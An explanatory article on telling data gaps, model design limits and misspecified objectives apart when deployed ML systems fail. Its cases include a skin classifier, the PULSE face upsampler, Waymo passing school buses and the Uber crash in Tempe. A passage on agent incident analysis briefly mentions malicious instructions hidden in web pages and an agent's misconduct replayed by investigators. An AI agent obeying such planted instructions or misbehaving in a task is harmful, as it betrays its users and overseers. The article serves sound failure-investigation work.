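# Telling missing data apart from model blind spots when deployed systems fail

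## The three causes and why they look alike

A deployed machine learning system can fail because its training data left something out, because its design cannot express the right behaviour, or because its developers trained it towards the wrong target. All three faults can produce the same mistake, but each needs a different repair: collecting data, rebuilding the model, or redefining the goal. Most of these repairs are expensive.

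### How a model is built, and what deployment changes

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers gather training examples, each an input, such as a photograph, usually paired with a label that gives the desired answer. They choose an architecture, which is a chain of calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. The architecture determines which models are possible, and each setting of the parameters gives one of them. Developers also choose an objective, a formula that ranks these models. The objective is a loss for most classifiers, measuring how far the outputs are from the labels, and a reward for systems that learn by trial and error. Training searches for parameters that do well on the objective, but it may not find the best ones.

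The developers next run a held-out test, which evaluates the model on data from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate the usual split with a hypothetical loan-approval system. A team with records on 1,000 people might train on 600, use 100 to choose between candidate models, and keep 300 for the final test. Because all the records share a source, a good score shows that the model works well on new data from that source.

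The mix of inputs a system receives in use is its deployment distribution, which may not resemble the training data. A good average score can also hide a failure slice, a describable group of inputs on which the system does much worse than elsewhere. And a model may rely on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations that matter. For example, if dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, a classifier can score well by detecting rulers. If the same training setup can produce either a ruler detector or a mole detector with equal held-out scores, this is called underspecification. Telling the two detectors apart requires a stress test, an evaluation designed to check one required behaviour that the held-out test does not check. In this case, testing on images with the rulers cropped out would be enough.

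### One missed melanoma, three explanations

In a hypothetical clinic, a family doctor photographs a mole, a skin-lesion classifier returns a risk score, and patients with high scores see a dermatologist. The classifier flags 90 of every 100 melanomas on light skin and 60 of every 100 on dark skin.

Perhaps the hospital that supplied the photographs treated few dark-skinned patients. That would be a data gap, meaning that the training data has too few examples, or none, of a kind the system encounters in use. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a similar problem in mole classifiers that match board-certified dermatologists overall but do worse on skin of colour, and attributes the shortfall to open datasets of mostly fair-skinned patients.

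Suppose the photographs are plentiful, but the architecture first shrinks each one to 64 by 64 pixels, which erases the texture that marks melanoma on dark skin. No parameter setting can recover that texture, so this is a representational limit. The term also covers a milder case, in which a good parameter setting exists but ordinary training does not reach it.

Or suppose the photographs and the architecture are both adequate, but the developers had no pathology results, so they used "biopsied" as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for "malignant". If doctors biopsied fewer of the malignant moles on dark skin, a classifier that predicts biopsies perfectly will meet its training objective but give those moles low scores and miss the cancers. This fault is objective misspecification, in which the label, loss or reward used in training differs from what the system was meant to achieve.

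In all three cases, the family doctor sees a photograph, a low score and, months later, a diagnosis. The tally is also 90 against 60 each time. "Too few images of dark skin" seems right in every case, but acting on it fixes only the data gap. More photographs will not restore texture that the architecture discards, and more biopsy labels will reproduce the old referral habits.

Suresh and Guttag make the same point with two imagined colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses more cases in women, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and sees the model improve. The other builds a model to rate job applicants from their résumés, finds that it marks women down, adds many more résumés from women, and sees no change. The hiring model had learned from human ratings, and the ratings on the new résumés came from the same kind of source.

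Investigators could not have told the two cases apart by studying the error more closely. They have to intervene or look inside the model. They may try inoculation, which is further training on a small number of failing examples to see whether the failure goes away. Or they may train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to find out whether those activations carry some piece of information.

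### Missing examples and missing measurements

In a spreadsheet with one row per patient and one column per measured quantity, "we need more data" can mean more rows or more columns. A data gap is a shortage of rows. If the spreadsheet lacks a column for a quantity that the right answer depends on, the problem is a missing measurement, and adding more rows with the same columns cannot help.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used this distinction to analyse why a classifier errs more often on one group than another. Where the gap comes from unstable predictions for a small group, they advise collecting more samples from that group. Where the inputs are less informative for that group, part of the gap does not depend on the choice of model or the size of the training set, and may be reducible only by adding variables. They also prove that if the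 best achievable error differs between two groups, no model can equalise their expected errors without extra information, unless it predicts worse than the available inputs allow. For the skin classifier, that would mean missing more melanomas on light skin.

Whether lost detail counts as a missing measurement or a representational limit depends on where one draws the edge of the model. The texture is a missing measurement if the clinic's camera records only 64 by 64 pixels, but the limit is representational if the camera records a sharp image and the architecture shrinks it to that size. The later layers receive the same low-resolution image in both cases, but the first problem requires buying better cameras and the second requires changing the network.

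Some error remains even after every feasible measurement has been taken. Two moles may match in every recorded respect even though only one is malignant. Statisticians call this uncertainty irreducible, but it is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If a new blood test could help distinguish the moles, some of the error would then be due to a missing measurement.

### Causes outside the three

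Many failures have nothing to do with what the model learned. A software bug may swap the red and blue channels of each photograph. A configuration file may carry over a referral threshold from an earlier version. The doctor may photograph the wrong mole, or see a high score and ignore it. Suresh and Guttag use the term "deployment bias" for a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it. Their example is courts that use a tool for predicting reoffending to help set the length of sentences.

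The same problem occurs with agents, language-model systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates faults in the model's reasoning from "verifier execution" faults, in which the automatic check on the agent's work crashes, times out or gives inconsistent results. Investigators who overlook this possibility can mistake a measurement error for a model failure. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents from their own failures, holds that a confirmed failure is not enough to show that the model should change. Where feasible, its procedure replays the failed case and varies the model, the written instructions and the tools independently. If the causes cannot be separated, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". Retraining on a misattributed case could teach the model to work around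 a broken tool.

### Why one failure can have several true diagnoses

Replays of this kind treat a cause as something that, had it been different, would have prevented the failure. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in a language model's chain of reasoning, explicitly defines a root cause as a step where replacing it and letting the model continue could produce a correct answer. Often several steps qualify, so the method picks the earliest one by convention. For agents, *DeFA* (2026) also requires a correct alternative to have been feasible at that point, and it compares the evidence when more than one step qualifies.

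Deployed models have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Suppose the skin classifier shrinks its photographs to 64 pixels and has also seen few of dark skin. Ten times as many examples might let it use a faint colour cue at that size, but the few it has might be enough at full resolution. Then "too little data" and "too coarse an input" are both correct diagnoses. Calling one of them the real cause is a convention, and the choice depends on what the team could have changed and how much money or effort each change would have taken.

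Sometimes the cause cannot be identified from the data, even in principle. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that for any training set one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the observations equally well but call for different remedies. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives an example with chest X-rays. A disease may be more common among the men in the dataset than the women; doctors may diagnose one group later, so that the disease looks more severe in that group; or hospitals may apply different labeling rules to the two groups. Each leads an ordinary classifier to rely on the patient's sex, so someone who knows the clinics has to find out which one occurred.

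The causes also interact, so the same labelling fault can be harmless or serious depending on how clearly the inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to. Jones and Glocker report an experiment in which researchers deliberately marked 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy in medical image datasets. They trained disease classifiers on the corrupted and on the clean labels and tested both on clean data. The damage depended on how well a classifier could tell the groups apart from the images alone, measured on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers scored 0.642 at identifying sex in one set of retinal photographs and 0.986 in one set of chest X-rays. When the score was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the score rose. The researchers' explanation is that a model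 that cannot distinguish the groups has to apply one rule to everybody, and the correctly labelled patients keep that rule roughly right.

Adding variables to make up for a missing measurement can backfire. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Nyarko and two Harvard colleagues showed that many risk models suffer from having too much data. Such models usually predict a proxy, and an added variable may improve the prediction of the proxy while making it a less accurate guide to the real target.

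### The PULSE dispute

In June 2020 AI researchers argued in public over whether bias comes only from the data or also from the model. The argument began with PULSE, a program from Duke University that produces sharp images of faces from blurry ones. It searches the outputs of StyleGAN, a ready-made generator of artificial faces, for a realistic face that matches the blurry input when shrunk (Menon, Damian and colleagues, *PULSE*, 2020). Many different faces can match the same input. At the most extreme setting the input has 16 by 16 pixels and the output 1,024 by 1,024, so the input lacks most of what would identify the person, and the generator's tendencies determine the rest.

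When given a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, PULSE produced the face of a white man. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) found that PULSE altered the apparent race of 76.4% of Black faces, compared with 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white ones.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and predicted that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African (quoted in full in Stinson 2025, *Fuck the Algorithm*). Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias" (reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures). LeCun answered that he had meant only this case. Kurenkov (2020), in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*, considers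 the broader reading of LeCun's first post reasonable. Johnson (2020) reports in VentureBeat that Gebru's own tutorial treated fairness as a matter of society as well as of datasets and mathematics.

Even the narrow claim is harder to settle than either side's posts suggest. In its favour, annotators for *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) judged 69% of 1,000 faces from StyleGAN's training set to be white and 4% to be Black, and a later version of the generator closely reproduced its training mix. Menon and colleagues had also tested their own search by changing the region it covers and restarting it from many random points, and neither change seemed to matter. Its success rate varied somewhat between groups (79.2% for Black faces and 83.4% for white ones), but too little to explain the problem, which left StyleGAN as the remaining explanation.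 But the artist Mario Klingemann, in a Verge report excerpted by the AI Incident Database, blamed the search. He got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN and the same Obama picture by starting from different random points, which contradicts Menon and colleagues' restart test. Neither result is strong evidence, because Klingemann worked from one photograph and Menon and colleagues gave no figures for their test.

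A year later, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner experiment in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They ran PULSE with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats, and it turned 80% of the cats into dogs and 2% of the dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions, it got 1% of the cats and 98% of the dogs wrong. These results fit LeCun's Senegal prediction well, because changing the training data changed which animal PULSE usually got wrong.

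The four-to-one majority of dogs in the data does not alone explain why nearly all the answers were dogs. Jalal and colleagues show how the program's goal can produce this result. If a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce a given blurry picture, and 80% of the animals are dogs, the probability that the picture shows a dog is at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A program designed to be right as often as possible will therefore answer "dog" every time. They propose drawing the answer at random in proportion to its probability, which makes the number of cats turned into dogs equal to the number of dogs turned into cats. Because there are fewer cats, their error rate is still higher. To equalise the rates as well, they reweight the training data so that both animals count the same.

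Changing the data alone changes the error, and so does changing only the reconstruction rule. A sharper input would have removed much of the problem whichever data or rule was used. LeCun was right that the data were a cause in this case, but wrong if he meant that they were the only one.

### Hooker's case against the data-only view

The best-known treatment of the general question is Hooker's *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), which argues against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. According to a summary by the research group FinRegLab, her examples include the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any single training example. Both affect accuracy for groups with few examples. Suresh and Guttag cite another example from Hooker's earlier work, in which engineers prune a network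 to make it compact and its remaining capacity goes to the most frequent features at the expense of rare ones.

Her argument is partly about where to direct effort. Repairing the data requires knowing in advance which attributes will matter and having reliable labels for them, and *Bias in the Machine?*, which restates the argument, says these conditions are rarely met. Adjusting the design may take less work. Defenders of the data-only view can reply that balanced data would have prevented the damage from pruning and privacy, since it falls on groups the data already underrepresented. This is often true, but changing the design would also have helped, so the reply doesn't show that the design played no part.

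Later work on image generators mostly supports Hooker. Maluleke and colleagues found that a common setting for improving picture quality, which keeps outputs closer to the average face, cut the share of Black faces from 4% to 0% with no change to the data or the trained model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) could raise or lower bias in trained diffusion models, the type behind many current image generators, by changing only the generation settings. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) found larger shifts between training data and output in small diffusion models than in large ones, though the shifts were small overall.

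It is less clear how much of a given bias comes from each source. Roos and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance of its training set. Much of the excess disappeared once the researchers accounted for the mismatch between the detailed captions used in training and the short prompts used in the test. *Position* (2026) notes that nobody has yet traced quantitatively how an imbalance in the data becomes a bias in the output across all the stages of training.

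## What accident investigations can and cannot establish

Anyone who doubted an explanation of PULSE's errors could download the program and run it again. When a commercial system fails on a public road, usually only the company can rerun it. Everyone else has to work backwards from video, official filings and the company's own account to find the change that would have prevented the incident. In one well-documented recent case, driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept passing stopped school buses after Waymo had announced a repair.

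Every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on an undivided two-lane road (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). The bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and away past the extended stop sign. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, learned of this from the press and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

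### Waymo's explanation

Waymo gave its diagnosis in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to describe a defect to the regulator. Waymo designs its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could therefore drive on if its software determined that it was blocking the bus. The features behind this were old, but according to Waymo the trouble began only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes wrongly determined that a car was in a bus's way.

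If Waymo is right, the cars failed because the software ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped. Too few school buses in the training data would not explain the failure, since the cars had already stopped or begun to stop. The ranking resembles objective misspecification, although it may have been in hand-written driving rules rather than in a training loss. The change in predictions was also a cause, because undoing either that change or the ranking would have prevented these incidents.

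Waymo chose to update its software so that it no longer puts "don't impede" ahead of "stay stationary" when a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. This change can help only if the car detects the lights or the stop arm.

### Comparing software versions

Waymo's argument relies on comparing software versions. If a failure appears with one release and never before it, the cause is probably something that release changed. This reasoning is strong when everything else stays the same, but the release is dated 20 August, and the school year in Austin, Texas, where most of the reported incidents happened, began on 19 August. Few school buses run in the summer, so cars with a constant chance of passing a stopped bus would have produced a jump in violations that autumn even if Waymo had not changed the software.

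The remedy is to compare rates of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers started from "increased rates" of such events, but the recall report gives no figures. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version it was running at the time of each incident. With that information, an outsider could check the August explanation.

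The public counts do not fit a single cause that appeared with the August release. Cameras on Austin Independent School District buses recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The first date is a day before the release date and weeks before most cars received the release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September or later, so at least seven of the Austin violations fall outside its explanation. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations "since May 2025", a period that also starts before the release, though they gave no dates for the individual incidents.

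The behaviour also varied. Waymo's defect affects cars that stop or begin to stop, then move off too soon. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some videos of cars that did not stop at all. An error about whether the car was blocking the bus might explain a few of these cases, if it occurred early enough in the approach, but a failure to recognise the bus or its signals would be a simpler explanation.

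In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asks whether the behaviour in these incidents was old or new, and sees a problem either way. If it was old, Waymo either missed it or left it alone until the press noticed. If it was new, the many safe miles driven with earlier software are little evidence of how safe the current cars are.

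Waymo could settle much of this by replaying the sensor recordings from the autumn encounters through the software from before August, and then through the August release with only the old prediction method restored. If the second version remains stopped at every bus, the prediction change was necessary for the failure. If it still drives past some of them, those incidents have another cause. The recall report mentions a "successful validation" of the fix, but that is a different test, because a fix can work on the cases that prompted it and still fail to change others.

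### The November fix

Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it wrote to the Austin school district that software changes were in place. The district's lawyers replied that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter. In one of them, according to the district, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

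These five incidents are weak evidence that the fix failed. The last of the 19 took place on or before 14 November and the rollout ended on the 17th, so all five cars may have been running the old software. Only the version number for each incident could show whether they were.

An incident on 1 December is far more informative, because by then every car had the update. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it, according to a district official quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*. The official concluded that the programming changes "did not resolve the issue". This is correct if the issue is cars passing buses, as the district saw it. But either the update failed to correct the priority rule, or it corrected the rule and a second fault remained. An engineer could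 tell which from a log entry recording whether the software had classified the car as being in the way.

Waymo announced the recall four days later. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company said its recent software fixes were sufficient and refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road at school pick-up and drop-off times. The recall formally recorded the update that the cars had already received in November and added no new software. Koopman counts two failed fixes by early 2026, and the district also treated the November update and the December recall as separate repairs, but the recall report describes only one repair.

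Austin's figures allow a rough check on whether that repair had any effect. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, so five came in the eight weeks or so after the rollout. The earlier pace was 1.5 a week. If three of the eight weeks were school holidays, we would expect about eight violations at that pace, and there would be a nearly one in five chance of seeing five or fewer even if the repair had no effect. The repair may have removed one cause among several, but the counts are too small to show it.

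### Data from a car park

In December Waymo and the district took two Waymo cars and seven buses to an Austin car park and ran tests there for four hours, School Transportation News reported. Waymo said its work with the district would help it understand the stop arms' lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). In February Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that the company was working with the district "to incorporate new data into our system", Land Line reported.

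This repair implies a different cause from the one in the recall report. Reordering two goals requires no new pictures of buses, whereas collecting recordings of their lights makes sense if the software has trouble recognising the signals, especially if it has seen too few of this kind, which would be a data gap. Waymo did not withdraw its first diagnosis, and each cause may explain different incidents.

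Recording more lights does not test whether a shortage of recordings was the problem. One test would be to fine-tune the software on a few of the failing examples (inoculation). Another would be to compare how often the software recognises the signals on Austin's buses with how often it recognises those on buses elsewhere, at the same distance and in the same light. If it does equally badly on both, Austin's particular lights are not the cause.

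The recordings would also be of little use if the fault were a missing measurement. A camera may miss a flashing light entirely if it samples only when the light is dark, or if another car blocks its view. A failure that depends on oncoming traffic or a queue of impatient drivers would also not show up in a car park.

### The remote agent's answer

The incident of 12 January 2026 has the fullest public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order repairs, described it in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, an Austin bus stopped on a five-lane undivided road to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three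 cars then passed the bus from behind.

The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars from a distance. Another car went by. The agent replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

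This record rules out several explanations. The car detected the bus, since it stopped and sent a question about it. Darkness, rain and a wet road played no part. There is also no sign of the fault described in the recall report, because the car set off after the human agent answered, and nothing published indicates that the software had classified the car as being in the way. The evidence favours a failure in two steps, in which the software was uncertain about the signals and the agent then gave the wrong answer. The car would probably have stayed in place if the agent had answered correctly or if the software had recognised the lights without help.

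The software may have requested confirmation because it lacked training examples of such lights, because it lacked a clear view of them, or because Waymo designed it to do so whenever it was unsure about a bus. The remote agent may have erred because of a poor image, an image taken between flashes, or too little time. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo for its criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus, the role of remote assistance in that decision, and video of any remote assistance in an incident.

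The NTSB has published no probable cause, so School Bus Fleet's headline was wrong to say that the agency had determined human error to be the cause. The NTSB labelled its facts preliminary and said that all aspects of the incident remained under investigation. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Blaming human error would suggest a narrow repair, such as retraining the agents, which would leave the software just as uncertain about the next bus. If Waymo uses its agents' answers as training labels, the mistaken "No" could even train the software to ignore these lights.

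Peña replied, in a statement that Blad quotes, that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that Waymo was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse. The comparison matters for deciding whether the cars should stay on the road during school hours, but it has little bearing on what caused the incidents.

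The human drivers may also have contributed to the failure. Four cars had driven past the bus before the Waymo moved. If its software treats the behaviour of other traffic as evidence, it would have counted those cars as evidence that the way was clear. Waymo could test this by deleting them from the recording and replaying it with everything else unchanged.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

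On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a past recall solved the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software update. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

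The timing of the violations contradicts Waymo's December 2025 claim that its fixes were sufficient, but it does not show that the update was useless. There were far more school weeks after the fix than between the August release and the fix, and by then the school districts, the press and the regulator were all looking for violations. Bot Mutiny also reports that NHTSA treats the total count as confidential, so nobody outside can work out a rate. In Austin, the count in mid-January was 19 violations before the fix and five after it. The majority that NHTSA places after the fix must therefore come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records.

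Waymo's point about citations is somewhat persuasive in Austin, where all 519 buses have cameras, provided that Waymo's cars still drive the same streets at the same hours. Elsewhere, a missing citation is weaker evidence. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see the car. The first event that Waymo linked to the defect happened on 22 September 2025. Waymo discovered it through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation.

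Even if the violations did stop in March, the cause would be uncertain. It could have been the new recordings, better instructions for the remote agents, or some other software change. NHTSA asked Waymo for a dated list of every relevant modification and the reason for each, which an investigator would need to match an improvement to its cause.

### One symptom, several mechanisms

A district official told School Transportation News that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, stopping and then going. This describes many of the incidents, but at least four mechanisms would produce that behavior. Koopman raises one that Waymo has not mentioned. A stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post, and he would expect a system that learns to drive end to end, from sensor data straight to driving decisions, to struggle with such a rare rule. He adds that nobody outside Waymo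 knows yet whether this contributed.

| Possible mechanism | What the car's log would contain | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The car believes it is blocking the bus | A predicted path for the bus that runs through the car | Change the priority or the predictions |
| The car is unsure whether the lights are active | Low or fluctuating confidence in the signals | More examples, or better sensing |
| The car treats the stop arm as an ordinary stop sign | Signals recognised, a completed stop, no reason to keep waiting | A rule or training that ties waiting to the signals |
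| The remote agent gives a wrong answer | A question, an answer and the time between them | Better images, instructions or safeguards for agents |

NHTSA's letter defines the behaviour under investigation by its symptom, which is passing a bus that is about to load, is loading or has just finished. A regulator needs a definition like that to find all the relevant cases. To fix the behaviour, engineers have to sort those cases again by mechanism, and NHTSA asks Waymo for the information they would need, including the causes, failure mechanism and failure mode of each behaviour. Without this second sorting, engineers can conclude that a fix failed when it cured one mechanism completely and the remaining incidents came from others. They can also credit a fix that did nothing if few incidents happen to occur that month.

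### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat at the wheel. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it treated her as standing still or travelling along the road and did not predict that she would cross. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then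 waited one second before responding. Uber had built in this delay, called "action suppression", to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

This sequence supports three diagnoses. The lack of any provision for jaywalkers was closer to a representational limit than a data gap, because thousands of recordings of jaywalkers would not have helped a design that did not allow for them. It would still look like a data gap to anyone who saw only the crash. The lost history was also closer to a representational limit, since the sensors had measured the pedestrian's movement and a later stage discarded the measurements. The suppressed braking reflects a choice about objectives, because Uber accepted slower reactions in exchange for fewer false alarms.

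The car's stopping distance helps to rank the three. At 43 miles per hour, or 19.2 metres per second, a car that brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared needs 19.2² / (2 × 7), or about 26 metres, to stop. The car was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the danger, so removing the one-second delay would have made the collision less severe but probably not prevented it. Four seconds before impact the car was more than 70 metres away, and a correct prediction then would have left ample room to stop. The faults in prediction therefore mattered more than the delay, though the delay removed the last chance to slow down.

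For the investigation, Volvo, which had built the car, also simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off for computer-controlled driving. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements. Uber replayed the crash with its revised software, and the simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo's test isolates the effect of turning on its braking system. Uber had by then made several changes, including ones that addressed the lost history and the delay, so its test establishes that the changes together would have been enough but doesn't establish which were necessary.

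The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, not any of these software faults. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The board's purpose is to prevent further accidents, and an attentive operator would have compensated for all three faults. An engineer would learn almost nothing from the probable cause about what to repair in the software. The same will apply to whatever probable cause the NTSB gives for Austin.

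### What investigators need on file

The Tempe analysis was possible because the car had recorded its labels and predictions as well as its speed. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asks for similar detail. For incidents without a crash, it requests video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after it, and a synchronised display of the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users. That display would test the recall report directly. If Waymo's explanation holds, it should show a predicted path for the bus that runs into space the car occupied.

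Most AI failures have no regulator to demand such files. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes Goals, Methods and Failures, the scheme that the AI Incident Database uses to classify incidents from public reports. Annotators record what the system was for, which techniques it used and which technical failures may have caused the harm. They mark each entry as known or potential, since outsiders nearly always know the goal, often know the method and seldom know the cause. Under this scheme, the lost tracking history in Tempe would count as known, while trouble recognising the lights in Austin would count as potential, even if it seems plausible. These labels discourage annotators from counting guesses as established causes, but they don't provide the missing evidence.

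Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) address that shortage in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors such as its training data, contextual factors such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that public reports rarely allow investigators to choose between these, because the useful material (the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its browsing history) is sensitive. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, and give investigators access on request. The 12 January incident illustrates why details of the tools matter. A remote agent is one more source of information for a car's software, and if the log had omitted the remote agent's "No", the car's decision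 would have looked like its own failure.

Investigators need access to the version of the system that failed as much as they need the logs, because they can't replay the failure without it. The UK AI Security Institute relied on such access to replay an agent's misconduct, and developers rely on stored earlier versions for post-mortems of language-model training. A company that overwrites each release with the next can no longer compare them.

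Even a perfect log covers only what happened after the model was trained. Investigators could learn from it that a Waymo gave a flashing light a confidence of 0.3 on a clear morning, with an unobstructed camera. They would need experiments on the data and the model to find out whether the training data held too few such lights or the network was unable to represent them.

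## Splitting the total error into parts

Investigators can estimate how much of a system's error rate over many cases comes from its data, its architecture and its objective by asking how much lower the rate would be for a series of better models. Most of those models are hypothetical, which limits how precise the estimates can be.

### The formula

Let R(h) be the true error of a model h, meaning the share of cases in the deployment distribution that it gets wrong, judged by what the system was meant to achieve. Three ideal predictors serve as comparisons:

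- f∗ is the best possible predictor from the available inputs, whatever its form.
- h_R is the best model in the family, that is, the parameter setting of the chosen architecture with the lowest true error.
- h_J is the model in the same family that does best on the training objective J, given unlimited examples from the deployment distribution and a perfect search.

The deployed model h comes from limited data and an imperfect search. Its error is

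R(h) = R(f∗) + [R(h_R) − R(f∗)] + [R(h_J) − R(h_R)] + [R(h) − R(h_J)]

The equation always holds, because every intermediate error appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Suppose the skin classifier is wrong about 20% of the photographs it receives in use, and that somebody could find out the other three errors:

| Predictor | True error | Added at this step | Cause of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
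| f∗ | 3% | 3 points | Missing measurement, or noise |
| h_R | 5% | 2 points | Representational limit |
| h_J | 9% | 4 points | Objective misspecification |
| h | 20% | 11 points | Data gap, small sample or imperfect optimisation |

The 20% error is therefore the sum of 3, 2, 4 and 11 percentage points. Unlimited data and a perfect search would remove the 11 points, leaving 9%. Going lower would require a better label than "biopsied", then a better architecture, then a better camera or a blood test. The milder kind of representational limit, where ordinary training misses a good parameter setting, is part of the 11 points, not the 2.

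Textbooks use a shorter version. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) divides the error above that of the best possible predictor into approximation error, which comes from the choice of model family, and estimation error, which comes from learning on a finite sample. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for imperfect optimisation. It gives an upper bound in which the sampling term is twice the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the family. Such a bound can guarantee that a model is good, but its terms may add up to far more than the actual error, so they cannot show how much each source contributed. Both versions measure success by the loss used in training, so neither includes error from a misspecified objective.

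### Why the terms are hard to pin down

A team can measure R(h) by checking a sample of deployment cases against the truth. Nobody can do this for the other three predictors, because finding f∗ would require the exact probability of melanoma for every possible photograph, and finding h_R or h_J would require unlimited data and a search that never gets stuck.

An upper bound on h_R's true error is easier to get than the exact value. If any model in the family reaches a true error of 6%, however the team found it, then h_R has a true error of at most 6%. Best-case optimisation, which trains the architecture under the most favourable conditions, relies on this. Failing to find such a model is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a better setting.

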